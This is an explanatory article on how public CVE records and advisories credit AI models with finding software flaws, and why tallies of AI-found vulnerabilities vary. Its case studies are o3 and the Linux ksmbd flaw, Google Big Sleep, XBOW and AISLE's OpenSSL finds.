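# Counting and attributing AI-credited CVEs in public security advisories

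## What a CVE record says about who found a flaw

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international programme that began in 1999, gives each publicly disclosed software flaw its own number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, maintains the programme, and the US Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, sponsor it. Each number has a CVE record, a public entry that describes one vulnerability, names the product it affects and gives at least one link to further information.

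AI models now help find software flaws, and companies, researchers and journalists keep tallies of how many. In 2025 and 2026, people began to build some of these tallies by searching public CVE records for the names of models and their makers. This search finds AI-credited CVEs, which are those whose record or advisory names an AI model, system or company in connection with the discovery. It misses some AI-found flaws because many records omit how the flaw was found. The gap between the number of AI-credited CVEs and the number of AI-found flaws depends on who writes the records, what the rules allow them to write, and how many CVE numbers they give to one stretch of faulty code.

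### From finding to record

In an invented example, a security researcher named Ana Ruiz runs an AI model called ExampleModel over Examplezip, an open-source library on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model flags a place where a malformed file makes the library write past the end of its memory. Ruiz now has a finding, a suspected or confirmed flaw as its discoverer counts it, and nobody else can see it. Many findings never get past this stage. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

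Ruiz confirms the flaw and sends it to Examplezip's maintainers, the people who run the project, through GitHub's private reporting form. By default she has to supply a summary, details, a proof of concept and the impact. The form also has an optional box labelled "I used AI assistance to find or write up this report", according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*. A tick can therefore mean that a model found the flaw or that it helped write the report, and GitHub's instructions don't mention displaying the answer publicly. GitHub also limits reporters to five reports per project in 24 hours unless the maintainers have marked them as trusted. At that rate, sending 200 findings in one library one by one would take at least 40 days.

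According to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure*, Ruiz's report is also a proposed draft of the advisory, the notice in which a software maker or project describes a flaw and its fix. Ruiz may therefore have written the first version of the public text. The maintainers revise the draft and fix the code in a private copy of the project. Ruiz can help with the fix, but only the maintainers can merge it.

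Examplezip's maintainers next need a CVE number from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program allows to assign CVE numbers and publish the records. Many CNAs are software makers that number the flaws in their own products; others are research groups, bug bounty firms or national response teams. GitHub is also a CNA and serves projects that no other CNA covers. The maintainers request a number from inside the draft advisory, and GitHub usually reviews the request within 72 hours. GitHub's *Removing the stigma of a CVE* explains that GitHub staff check that the request meets the CVE Program's rules and write a condensed summary of the flaw. The summary in the CVE record is therefore written by someone who did not find or fix the flaw.

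The maintainers then publish the advisory, and GitHub publishes the CVE record afterward, according to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*. The advisory has its own identifier, which begins with GHSA (GitHub Security Advisory). Maintainers can also publish without requesting a CVE number, in which case the advisory has only its GHSA identifier.

Outside GitHub, different parties write the advisories and records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA whose scope best fits the product the first chance to assign a number. That CNA is often the product's maker, and a maker that is a CNA writes both the advisory and the record. If the maker is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers that the maker request the number, but accepts a request from the discoverer if the maker is unwilling or cannot be reached.

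The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards institute NIST, typically has a copy of a new CVE record within an hour. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, its staff then add severity scores, a category of weakness and machine-readable product names. They do this only for known exploited vulnerabilities and for flaws in software that the federal government uses or that counts as critical. None of these additions concerns the discoverer, so for a tally of AI finds, an NVD entry only repeats the evidence in the CVE record.

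GitHub also keeps a central advisory database, into which it automatically imports entries from the NVD feed without reviewing them. Every entry gets a GHSA identifier, even if nobody reported the flaw on GitHub. Adding a count of CVEs to a count of GHSAs therefore counts many flaws twice, while counting only CVEs leaves out advisories that never received a CVE number.

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not assign CVE numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw that a model finds in a bank's in-house software will normally have no CVE record. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that CISA's guidance of 25 August 2026 warns federal agencies that the CVE programme is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities.

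### One number or several

Under the CVE Program rule in force since 25 August 2026, "CNAs SHOULD assign different CVE IDs to different, Independently Fixable Vulnerabilities." Suppose ExampleModel had flagged twelve places in Examplezip that all call one faulty function. If repairing that function fixes all twelve, they should share one CVE ID. There should be twelve IDs if each place instead lacks its own check.

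Under the counting rules, two errors count as one vulnerability if one does harm only because of the other, as when a buffer overflow happens only after an integer overflow. Products that contain the same vulnerable code share one CVE, but products with similar flaws in separately written code should each get their own. If the flaw is in a specification that many products implement, one CVE covers them all, unless the specification can be implemented securely, in which case each known vulnerable implementation gets its own. A product never gets a new CVE for updating a library to a fixed version.

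A CNA should assign one CVE ID when it cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, but more than one when it cannot tell whether two products share the vulnerable code. The rules list the number of assignments among the matters CNAs must judge, so two competent CNAs could turn the same twelve findings into different numbers of CVEs.

The total can also change after publication, since CNAs may merge, split or reject records, for instance when two turn out to describe the same flaw. The year in a CVE number doesn't reliably show when the record was published, because a CNA may use the year it reserved the number and publish the record the next year. The revision history shows no change to the counting rules since the previous version, of May 2025.

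A CVE count is therefore closer to the number of separate repairs, as CNAs judge them, than to the number of findings a model flagged. Twelve findings can become one CVE even if all twelve are correct.

### The credits field

A CVE record can name who found a flaw, but it does not have to. CNAs may give credit in optional parts of the record, mainly the credits field, or in their own advisories. The rules forbid them from crediting people, organisations or tools in the description, the part most readers see.

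An entry in that field is free text of up to 4,096 characters, with a language code. A role may accompany it, and the CVE Program's format makes that optional too. There are ten roles:

| Role | What it covers |
|---|---|
| finder | Identifies the vulnerability |
| reporter | Notifies the maker or a CNA |
| analyst | Confirms the flaw or checks its severity |
| coordinator | Helps the parties to coordinate their response |
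| remediation developer | Prepares a code change or other remedy |
| remediation reviewer | Reviews the remedy for effectiveness and completeness |
| remediation verifier | Tests the remedy or the flaw |
| tool | Gives the name of a tool that helped to discover or identify the flaw |
| sponsor | Supports the discovery or the repair |
| other | Anything else |

A record for the Examplezip flaw that credits Ruiz as finder and the model as tool would look like this, with most required fields left out. The CVE Program reserves the prefix CVE-1900 for examples.

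```json
{
  "cveMetadata": {
    "cveId": "CVE-1900-10001",
    "state": "PUBLISHED"
  },
  "containers": {
    "cna": {
      "descriptions": [
        { "lang": "en",
          "value": "Buffer overflow in Examplezip before 2.4.1." }
      ],
      "credits": [
        { "lang": "en", "value": "Ana Ruiz", "type": "finder" },
        { "lang": "en", "value": "ExampleModel", "type": "tool" }
      ]
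    }
  }
}
```

This record is about as clear as they get, but it still leaves a lot out. The role "tool" can mean a fuzzer, a program that feeds software malformed input until something breaks, as well as a language model, so a reader has to recognise the name to tell which it was. No field shows how much of the work the tool did. The record would be the same whether Ruiz studied the code for a month and asked the model for a second opinion, or typed one instruction and left the rest to the model.

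The format also allows a single credit line, "Ana Ruiz using ExampleModel", with no role. A record could instead list the model as finder, name only the company that makes it, or omit credits, as many records do. A search for the role "tool" finds the version above but none of these. A search for the model's name finds more of them, but misses records where the CNA named only the company or the person.

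A CVE record can name the finder of a flaw in more than one place. The CNA that assigned the number fills in the main container, and other organisations, which the programme calls Authorized Data Publishers, can add their own containers, which can include credits. A separate "source" element can also hold information on who discovered the flaw. A count that reads only the main credits list may miss a name that appears elsewhere in the record.

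GitHub's advisories use nearly the same vocabulary, but GitHub assigns two of the roles automatically. According to GitHub's *Security advisories now have multiple types of credits*, it began doing so in March 2023, when it adopted the ten roles from version 5.0 of the CVE format. Anyone credited after sending a private report becomes a "reporter", so Ruiz would carry that label by default even though she is also the finder. Anyone whose edit to the central database GitHub accepts becomes an "analyst", whatever the edit was.

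Credits on GitHub also belong to accounts. According to GitHub's *Creating a security advisory*, the advisory's author looks a person up by username, email address or full name, GitHub sends an invitation, and the name appears only if the person accepts. ExampleModel could be credited as a tool only if somebody ran an account in its name and accepted the invitation for it. Otherwise, the maintainers can still thank the model in the text of the advisory, but the CVE record might not name it, because GitHub's staff might not copy the thanks into the CVE description.

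The CVE Program's Quality Working Group maintains the record format, and the CVE Board makes the final decision on changes, according to the program's *CVE Record Format*. Some proposals would add a dedicated AI label. But when the Board heard about the release candidate for version 5.2.0, the changes it noted concerned affected products, not credits.

### Three things people call "AI CVEs"

The phrase "AI CVE" can mean a flaw that someone found with AI, a flaw in an AI product, or a flaw in code that an AI tool wrote. One flaw can fit all three meanings. Flaws in AI products get CVE numbers on the same terms as other flaws, because the rules forbid CNAs from basing an assignment decision solely on the type of technology. As a result, a search for "Claude" can return both flaws that Anthropic's Claude models helped to find and flaws in Anthropic's own Claude software.

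Identifying flaws in AI-written code requires a different method, because the evidence is in the code's history and a CVE record has no field for it. Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab started a public tracker, *Vibe Security Radar*, in May 2025. For each published advisory, the tracker looks for the commit (a saved change to the code) that fixed the flaw. It then traces the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them and checks that commit for signs of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether the commit caused the flaw.

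Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the Radar scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them high or critical in severity. It had a fix to work from for only 24% of the advisories, or about 11,200. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists six vulnerabilities linked to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

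The true number is probably higher, because Vibe Security Radar cannot detect tools that leave no signature and does not cover closed-source code or flaws without a public patch. The steep rise is harder to interpret, because either more AI-written code or more developers leaving the signature lines in place would produce it. The site also uses "CVE" loosely, since its list of "real CVEs" includes a flaw in the PDF library PDFME that it identifies only by a GHSA.

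One of the Radar's entries, CVE-2026-33890, is a high-severity flaw in the program MyTube that let outsiders gain administrator rights. The Radar links the faulty code to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The flaw is therefore an "AI CVE" in the sense that an AI tool reportedly wrote the code, but it belongs in a count of AI discoveries only if separate evidence shows that a model helped find it.

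## OpenAI's o3 and the 2025 flaw in the Linux kernel's SMB server

A CVE record can omit credit to an AI model even when detailed public evidence shows that the model helped find the flaw. For example, the record for CVE-2025-37899, a flaw in the Linux kernel's SMB server, credits neither OpenAI's o3 nor the security researcher Sean Heelan, although Heelan published his prompts, his success rates and o3's report of the flaw on his blog in May 2025.

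Heelan had been searching for flaws in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB3 protocol. According to *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, he started the project as a break from building tools based on language models. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, he decided to test it on ksmbd flaws that he had already found. During the test, o3 reported a flaw that he didn't know about. It was a "zeroday", meaning that the software's developers didn't know about it either.

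### The flaw

A use-after-free happens when one part of a program releases a block of memory for reuse while another part is still using it. The block may then hold something else, so the program can crash or act on the wrong data.

CVE-2025-37899 is a use-after-free in ksmbd's logoff code. ksmbd stores the user's details for each session, and two network connections can share a session. When a client logged off over one connection, ksmbd waited for that connection's requests to finish and then freed the user's details, even if a request on the other connection still needed them. Heelan's *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in session logoff* (2025) deletes the four lines that freed the details at logoff.

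The flaw Heelan used as his test, CVE-2025-37778, involves the same user details. It was in the code for logging in with Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. ksmbd could free the details, fail to replace them and then use them anyway. Heelan had found it by hand and estimated he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes.

### The experiment

Models of the time did worse as the amount of text grew, so Heelan gave o3 only about 3,300 lines of ksmbd. He included the code that handles a login request, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. He stopped at three levels because that was just deep enough to include everything needed to understand the Kerberos flaw, so his selection depended partly on already knowing about the flaw.

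In his prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free errors, briefly described ksmbd and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He had not tested whether this wording helped, and compared it to "saying a prayer". o3 had no tools, so it could read the code but not run it.

A model's answers vary from run to run, and Heelan ran the same query 100 times. o3 found the Kerberos flaw in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. He counted another 28 reports as false positives. These figures add up to 102, which he doesn't explain; a run or two may have produced more than one report. At a rate of 8 in 100, ten runs would have about a 57% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

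Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none. Heelan interpreted this as a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3. The evidence is thin, because two equally good models would differ by at least as much as o3 and Sonnet 3.7 did about one time in five. In the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a commenter also suspected that Heelan had not given Sonnet 3.7 space to reason before it wrote its report.

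Heelan then gave o3 the code for all of ksmbd's request handlers at once, about 12,000 lines, and ran the query another 100 times. This time o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. While reading the output of the other runs, he came across a report of a similar flaw in the logoff code, which became CVE-2025-37899.

Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50 but did not explain how he calculated it. The ratio would fit two useful runs in 100, one that found the known Kerberos flaw and one that found the new flaw. Other people soon turned the ratio into a success rate. Willison (2025) wrote that o3 found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs. A Telegram post logged by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, put the rate at about 1 run in 50. Heelan gives a figure of 1 in 100 for the Kerberos flaw, but for the new one he mentions only "a report" and gives no count.

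The models behind these results date from the first half of 2025, and later systems are much more capable. A team of AI agents found more than 20 CVEs over a few months, including two more in ksmbd, according to *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for known Firefox flaws 181 times in a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

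Some of the difficulties Heelan met persisted into 2026. In *Needles and haystacks*, the security company Semgrep tested newer models on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 missed the flaw in 6 of 8 runs on the whole file but identified it when given only the faulty function. Flaws that depend on timing, such as the logoff flaw, also remained harder than others. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known Linux kernel flaws, and one of the two model settings it compared reproduced 20.8% of the timing-dependent flaws and 55.3% of the rest.

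### Who found it

Heelan chose ksmbd, selected the code, specified which kind of error o3 should look for and set up the repeated runs. o3 read the code and wrote the first description of the logoff flaw, including which two operations could collide. Heelan read the reports, recognised that this one described a real flaw he hadn't known about, and wrote the fix. Namjae Jeon and Steve French, who maintain ksmbd, approved the fix.

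The recognition step mattered because a script that scored each run only on whether it named the Kerberos flaw would have marked the logoff report as a false positive. A commenter in the Hacker News thread argued that Heelan could tell real bugs from false reports because he knew the code so well, and that the real gains would come from automating that judgment. Another replied that many people who use AI can't make it, so open-source projects receive a lot of spam.

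A credit line for this flaw could take at least three forms.

"Found by Heelan" credits the person who picked out the correct report and took responsibility for it. But it would be just as true of CVE-2025-37778, which he found without a model. It also omits that he first learned of the logoff flaw by reading o3's output.

The Cyber Express headline "AI Finds What Humans Missed: OpenAI's o3 Spots Linux Zero-Day" credits o3 with finding the flaw, and Heelan uses similar words in one of his own headings. This wording describes the model's part fairly, since o3 explained the error as well as pointing to a suspicious line. But it also suggests that o3 worked alone, when o3 was given code chosen by a person and a hint about the type of flaw, and could not check its own report.

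"Found by Heelan using o3" fits the evidence best. It matches the title of his post, and Tech Monitor likewise credited Heelan, "who leveraged the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 model". In a CVE record, this would mean crediting Heelan as finder and o3 as tool. What counts as a tool is still debatable, though. Willison wrote that Heelan had used "my LLM tool to help find the bug", referring to a command-line program that sends prompts to models. That program was part of the process but did none of the analysis.

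In the comments under Heelan's post, a reader named Ryan objected to the model's share of the credit. He argued that language models do not reason or understand code, and that Heelan had technically discovered the flaw himself while reviewing the model's false positives. He added that the new flaw was unsurprising because it resembled the one Heelan was testing for.

Heelan replied that he was not claiming that o3 had any human-like quality. He wrote that readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that solved a similar problem. He found it more useful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, whose many outputs are worth having if there is a way to check them.

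Ryan was right that the two flaws are similar. Both involve the same user details, and the prompt asked for use-after-free errors, so the case is weak evidence that o3 could find unfamiliar kinds of flaw. His point about false positives is less convincing, because the 28 false positives came from the smaller experiment and the correct report of the new flaw came from the larger one. Whether models understand code also has little bearing on the credit line, since a CVE record can list a fuzzer as a tool without implying that it understands code.

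By 2026 some researchers were openly using the combined form. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found a Linux kernel flaw nicknamed Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, and disclosed that he had used his company's AI tool, Xint Code. Infosecurity Magazine's headline credited an "AI-Equipped Security Researcher".

### A second CVE that o3 probably influenced

o3's report also led Heelan to a mistake of his own. His fix for the Kerberos flaw, *ksmbd: Fix dangling pointer in krb_authenticate* (2025), cleared ksmbd's pointer to the user's details after freeing them. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the details in the moment between the two steps. Heelan writes that he realised his fix was insufficient when he read o3's report. He then went back to the reports from the Kerberos experiment. In some of them o3 had suggested the same inadequate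 fix, and in others it had spotted the problem.

The kernel team gave this remaining problem its own number, CVE-2025-37924. Its description in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, closely matches Heelan's account (*CVE-2025-37924*, 2025). Heelan also wrote this fix, which reached the main kernel code in the same batch as the logoff fix (Torvalds, *Merge tag 'v6.15-rc4-ksmbd-server-fixes'*). But Heelan's post never mentions CVE-2025-37924, so o3's part in it is an inference from these matching details.

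None of the three credit lines suits CVE-2025-37924 well. o3 had described the flaw in some of its earlier reports, but Heelan noticed it only after reading about a different one. It should probably be included in a tally of every flaw AI helped to discover, but the case for including it is weaker if the tally covers only flaws that a model reported and a person then confirmed.

### The public record

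The Linux kernel team, which is the CNA for the kernel, published the record for CVE-2025-37899 on 20 May 2025, two days before Heelan's post. CERT.dk's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) reproduces the record in full. The team's description repeats the explanation from Heelan's fix, which does not mention o3, and the team's part of the record has no credits.

On 24 May the CVE Program added links to Heelan's post and the Hacker News thread in its own container in the record. The kernel team updated its part of the record two days later but still added no credits. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), last modified in April 2026, has no credits either and lists Heelan's post only as a reference.

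The omission appears unrelated to AI. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025), the official record of the flaw that Heelan found by hand, also credits nobody, even after an update in August 2026.

Changes to the Linux kernel also end with lines that state who wrote, approved or tested them, and a "Reported-by" line names whoever told the developers about the problem. The fix for CVE-2025-37899 has no "Reported-by" line, probably because Heelan wrote the fix himself and had no need to record his own report. A fix for a different flaw, Jeon's *ksmbd: fix session use-after-free in multichannel connection* (2025), does include "Reported-by: Sean Heelan". The fixes for the Kerberos flaw and the logoff flaw list the same names and roles, so these lines don't show which flaw was found manually and which was found with o3. The kernel project had not yet introduced "Assisted-by", its later tag for naming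 AI tools.

Other databases copied the record without adding a credit. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) links to Heelan's post. A later copy of the NVD data in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-37899* (2025) labels the post "Third Party Advisory", although Heelan found the flaw and wrote the fix. Tenable's *CVE-2025-37899* links to Heelan's code repository, whose name begins "o3_finds".

Counting the copies as separate flaws could inflate the total. By mid-2026 OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) listed 17 Ubuntu security notices and one Debian notice that covered the flaw, plus a separate identifier from the European Union's vulnerability database. The flaw also has a GHSA identifier in GitHub's database. Copies can also mix up neighbouring flaws. The Linux distribution openEuler filed Heelan's *ksmbd: fix use-after-free in kerberos authentication*, the fix for CVE-2025-37924, under CVE-2025-37778.

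Severity scores also differ. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists the company's own score of 4.7 out of 10, 7.8 from the NVD, and 8.8 from the CVE Program's site. A tally of high-severity flaws, which start at 7.0, would exclude this one only if it used Red Hat's score.

The table compares ways of searching for AI-found flaws among Heelan's three CVEs. An ideal search would return CVE-2025-37899, probably CVE-2025-37924, and not CVE-2025-37778.

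| Search method | CVE-2025-37899 (o3 reported it) | CVE-2025-37924 (o3 probably prompted it) | CVE-2025-37778 (found by hand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits field, for a model or tool | Missed | Missed | Not returned |
| Description, for "o3" or "OpenAI" | Missed | Missed | Not returned |
| "Reported-by" lines in the fixes | Missed | Missed | Not returned |
| Web addresses in the references, for "o3" | Found | Missed | Not returned |
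| Every CVE number in Heelan's post | Found | Missed | Returned wrongly |
| Every ksmbd fix that Heelan wrote | Found | Found | Returned wrongly |
| Reading his post alongside the fixes | Found | Found, by inference | Not returned |

The count of AI-found flaws in these three records ranges from zero to three, depending on the method. Only one automatic search in the table returns CVE-2025-37899 without a false match, and it works because Heelan happened to put "o3" in the title of his post and his blog copied the title into the web address. A search of the original record's references for "OpenAI" would find nothing. A search for "o3" across all CVE records would also need checking by hand, since "-O3" is a common compiler setting.

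CVE-2025-37899 is an AI-credited CVE only if a model's name in a linked URL counts as the record naming the model. Otherwise, the count excludes one of the best-documented AI-assisted finds of 2025.

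## Big Sleep, XBOW and AISLE: credits that name an AI system or its maker

The kernel team named neither Heelan nor o3 in its record for CVE-2025-37899. Other software makers do give credit for flaws that AI helped to find, but their wording varies. Chrome's developers have credited Google Big Sleep, an AI agent, much as they would credit a researcher. Microsoft has credited XBOW, a name shared by a company and its AI tool. The OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, names people and puts their employer in brackets, as in "Stanislav Fort (Aisle Research)". AISLE builds an AI system that searches code for flaws, but readers can't tell that from the credit alone.

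### An AI system as finder

Google DeepMind built Big Sleep with Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws. Chrome's release notes of 26 August 2025 list CVE-2025-9478, a critical use-after-free in the browser's graphics code, as "Reported by Google Big Sleep". Apple's November 2025 notes for iOS 26.1 credit "Google Big Sleep" for five flaws in WebKit, Safari's browser engine.

These flaws are easy to count because a search of the notices for "Big Sleep" returns them and little else. But the credit names none of the people involved. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch in August 2025 that the agent finds and reproduces each flaw without human help, and that an expert then checks the report before Google sends it. Heelan did the same kind of check on o3's report. The credit also leaves out whoever chose the code for Big Sleep to examine.

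Big Sleep's first well-known find seems never to have received a CVE number. In October 2024, it found a memory error in SQLite, a small database engine built into many phones and browsers. SQLite's developers fixed the error the same day, before any official release included it. In July 2025, Google announced another SQLite flaw that Big Sleep had found, CVE-2025-6965. Counting only CVEs would therefore date Big Sleep's first SQLite find about nine months too late.

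### A company and its tool under one name

XBOW sells an AI tool for penetration testing, which uses authorized attacks on a running system to find its weaknesses. Waisman's *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (2026) reports that Microsoft's March 2026 release credited XBOW with CVE-2026-21536, a critical flaw in the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program that let outsiders run their own code on the service. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23569 · Microsoft · Devices Pricing Program* (2026) also credits "Xbow" and names no person.

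The CVE record doesn't include this credit. A copy at GCVE (2026) shows that Microsoft published the record on 5 March and that it still had no credits field after an update on 19 June. Microsoft publishes its acknowledgments for CVEs separately, in its Security Update Guide, so anyone who searched only CVE records for "XBOW" would miss the flaw.

A credit to "XBOW" could mean that the tool found the flaw alone, or that the company's staff found it with the tool. Microsoft may not have decided which. Researchers set their own "Preferred Name" for another of Microsoft's recognition pages. If the Security Update Guide uses the same setting, the credit shows only how the reporter chose to be named.

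Waisman, who writes for XBOW, says that an autonomous AI found CVE-2026-21536 without access to the source code. He gives no technical details because Microsoft asked XBOW to keep them private for now. Outsiders therefore have to rely on XBOW's account of the AI's role, whereas they could check o3's role against the prompts and results that Heelan published.

### Whether CVE-2026-21536 was the first

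The claim that this flaw was a first began cautiously. On 10 March 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Ben McCarthy, an engineer at the security company Immersive, considered it "one of the first vulnerabilities identified by an AI agent" to receive a CVE attributed to Windows. The website OpenClawAI later used the heading "First Critical CVE Discovered by an AI Agent", which drops both "one of" and Windows. XBOW's own claim is narrower. Waisman writes that an autonomous AI had found critical vulnerabilities in Microsoft's cloud for the first time, and he counts two later flaws in the Bing search engine, CVE-2026-32194 and CVE-2026-32191, among them.

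The link to Windows is wrong because Microsoft's record lists the Devices Pricing Program as the only affected product and tags it as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft runs the service and fixed the flaw itself, so Windows users had nothing to install.

The broader versions are false because there are earlier cases. In 2024 Google used a language model to write test programs for a fuzzer, and one of them exposed CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL. OpenSSL disclosed the flaw in October 2024, about 17 months before Microsoft published CVE-2026-21536.

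| Version of the claim | Earlier case, or problem |
|---|---|
| First CVE that AI helped to find | CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, October 2024 |
| First CVE for a flaw that a language model described | CVE-2025-37899 in the Linux kernel, May 2025 |
| First CVE that a software maker credited to an AI agent | CVE-2025-9478 in Chrome, August 2025 |
| First critical CVE found by an AI agent | CVE-2025-9478, which Chrome rated critical |
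| First Windows CVE found by an AI agent | The flaw is not in Windows |
| First critical flaw found by an autonomous AI in Microsoft's cloud | No obvious earlier case |

The cases in the table are early examples, and some may have predecessors, but they rule out CVE-2026-21536 as the first in the top four rows.

Whether a flaw is critical depends on whose scale is used. Chrome rated CVE-2025-9478 critical on its own scale. If critical instead means a score of at least 9.0 out of 10, one example is CVE-2025-15467, an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE says its AI system discovered. OpenSSL published it on 27 January 2026 and rated it high, but NIST scored it 9.8.

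"Found by an AI agent" can also be read in more than one way. On 24 February 2026 Mozilla published 22 Firefox CVEs credited to seven named researchers "using Claude from Anthropic", and VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, lists 11 of them with a score of 9.8. If a person using a model counts, these are critical CVEs that predate CVE-2026-21536. They probably don't count if the AI has to work alone, but it is then harder to say whether CVE-2026-21536 counts either, because the evidence that XBOW's system worked autonomously comes from the company itself.

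The order could also change if "first" meant first found. Microsoft reserved the CVE number on 30 December 2025, about two months before it published the record, but neither the record nor Waisman's post gives the date of XBOW's report. XBOW was finding flaws well before then. Krebs on Security notes that XBOW had spent the past year at or near the top of the leaderboard on HackerOne, where companies pay for reports of flaws.

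XBOW's claim about Microsoft's cloud may well be true, but it is hard to test by searching CVE records, because the search would miss an earlier find whose record gave equally little detail.

### AISLE's 13 out of 14

OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026 fixed twelve flaws, and AISLE announced that its AI system had discovered all of them. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the announcement. Ten of the flaws had CVE-2025 numbers and two had CVE-2026 numbers. AISLE added three flaws from autumn 2025 to the ten and wrote that OpenSSL had credited it with 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned in 2025. With the two CVE-2026 numbers, its total over both releases was 15.

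OpenSSL's notices support the numerator. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [27th January 2026]*, which was sent to a public mailing list, covers the twelve flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* has a "Found by" line for each, and every line names at least one AISLE employee. Fort appears on eight and his colleague Luigino Camastra on the other four.

OpenSSL credits Fort with reporting two of the autumn flaws, CVE-2025-9230 on 9 August 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025) and CVE-2025-9232 on 16 August (OpenSSL, 2025). FreeBSD's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2025) names only him for these two and the third, CVE-2025-9231. That single advisory covers all three flaws, so counting FreeBSD's advisories would give AISLE one find instead of three.

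Even the figure of twelve depends on which email a reader saw. In the subject line, Mraz describes the message as "corrected" and says that it adds CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796. The earlier version would have given a count of ten.

The fourteenth CVE of 2025 appears to be CVE-2025-4575, a flaw in one of OpenSSL's command-line tools, which the project published in May 2025. AISLE was not involved in finding it. The figure of 13 out of 14 is therefore correct if "2025" refers to the year in the CVE number.

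AISLE's share of OpenSSL's 2025 CVEs falls from 13 of 14 to 3 of 6 if "2025" means the year of publication. OpenSSL published ten of AISLE's thirteen flaws in January 2026, which leaves AISLE with three for 2025. The other three published in 2025 were CVE-2025-4575, CVE-2024-13176 and CVE-2024-12797, the last two of which came out in January and February with 2024 numbers. AISLE's own count is arguably fairer to its work, since it reported all ten flaws during 2025, but a reader who compared that count with one by publication date would be misled.

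AISLE also shares some of the credit. Fort reported CVE-2025-11187 on 11 September 2025, and Hamza, from Metadust, independently reported it 33 days later, on 14 October. AISLE can still claim the original discovery, but it is the sole finder of at most 12 of the 14 flaws.

Credits can change after publication too. On 10 February 2026, two weeks after the release, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that CVE-2025-15467 affected a second type of message. A later post on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) adds him to the notice. If his report makes him a joint finder, AISLE's sole credits drop to 11.

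The evidence that AI found these flaws comes from AISLE. OpenSSL's notices give names, employers and dates but no methods, so they don't show how much the system did. The same is true of the fixes. AISLE says its AI system proposed the patches that OpenSSL accepted in five of the twelve cases. The advisory also lists five fixes developed by AISLE employees, but it credits all of them to people. One was developed jointly with Neil Horman, who also worked on other OpenSSL fixes.

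Credits like these can also lead to overcounting. An employee of an AI company can find a flaw by hand or with an ordinary fuzzer, and a tally by employer would still include it. AISLE's statement about its system, if readers accept it, resolves this for the twelve January flaws, but not for any flaws its staff reported later.

AISLE's share of 13 out of 14 also doesn't mean that it had found nearly everything. In the comments on Schneier's post, a reader called Celos argued that the vulnerabilities left behind are what matter. Later reports to OpenSSL partly support this. CVE-2025-15467 was in the code that handles CMS, a format for signed and encrypted messages. In February and March 2026, other people were first to report two more flaws in OpenSSL's CMS code, both in versions as old as 1.0.2. These flaws caused only low-severity crashes, but they were already in the code while AISLE was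 searching.

### One flaw in two companies' totals

Those two CMS flaws were among seven in OpenSSL's advisory of 7 April 2026. Another was CVE-2026-28386, which made OpenSSL read up to 15 bytes too far when it encrypted or decrypted data in a particular way on some newer processors. According to OpenSSL (2026), Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported it on 6 January and developed the fix, and it was "independently reported on 10th March 2026 by Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)".

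AISLE's *CVE-2026-28386*, an entry in the company's catalogue, is labelled "Discovered by AISLE" and also lists Gaynor among the reporters. The same flaw is in VulnCheck's April 2026 list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. Both entries are reasonable because staff at each company found the flaw, but adding AISLE's total to Anthropic's counts it twice.

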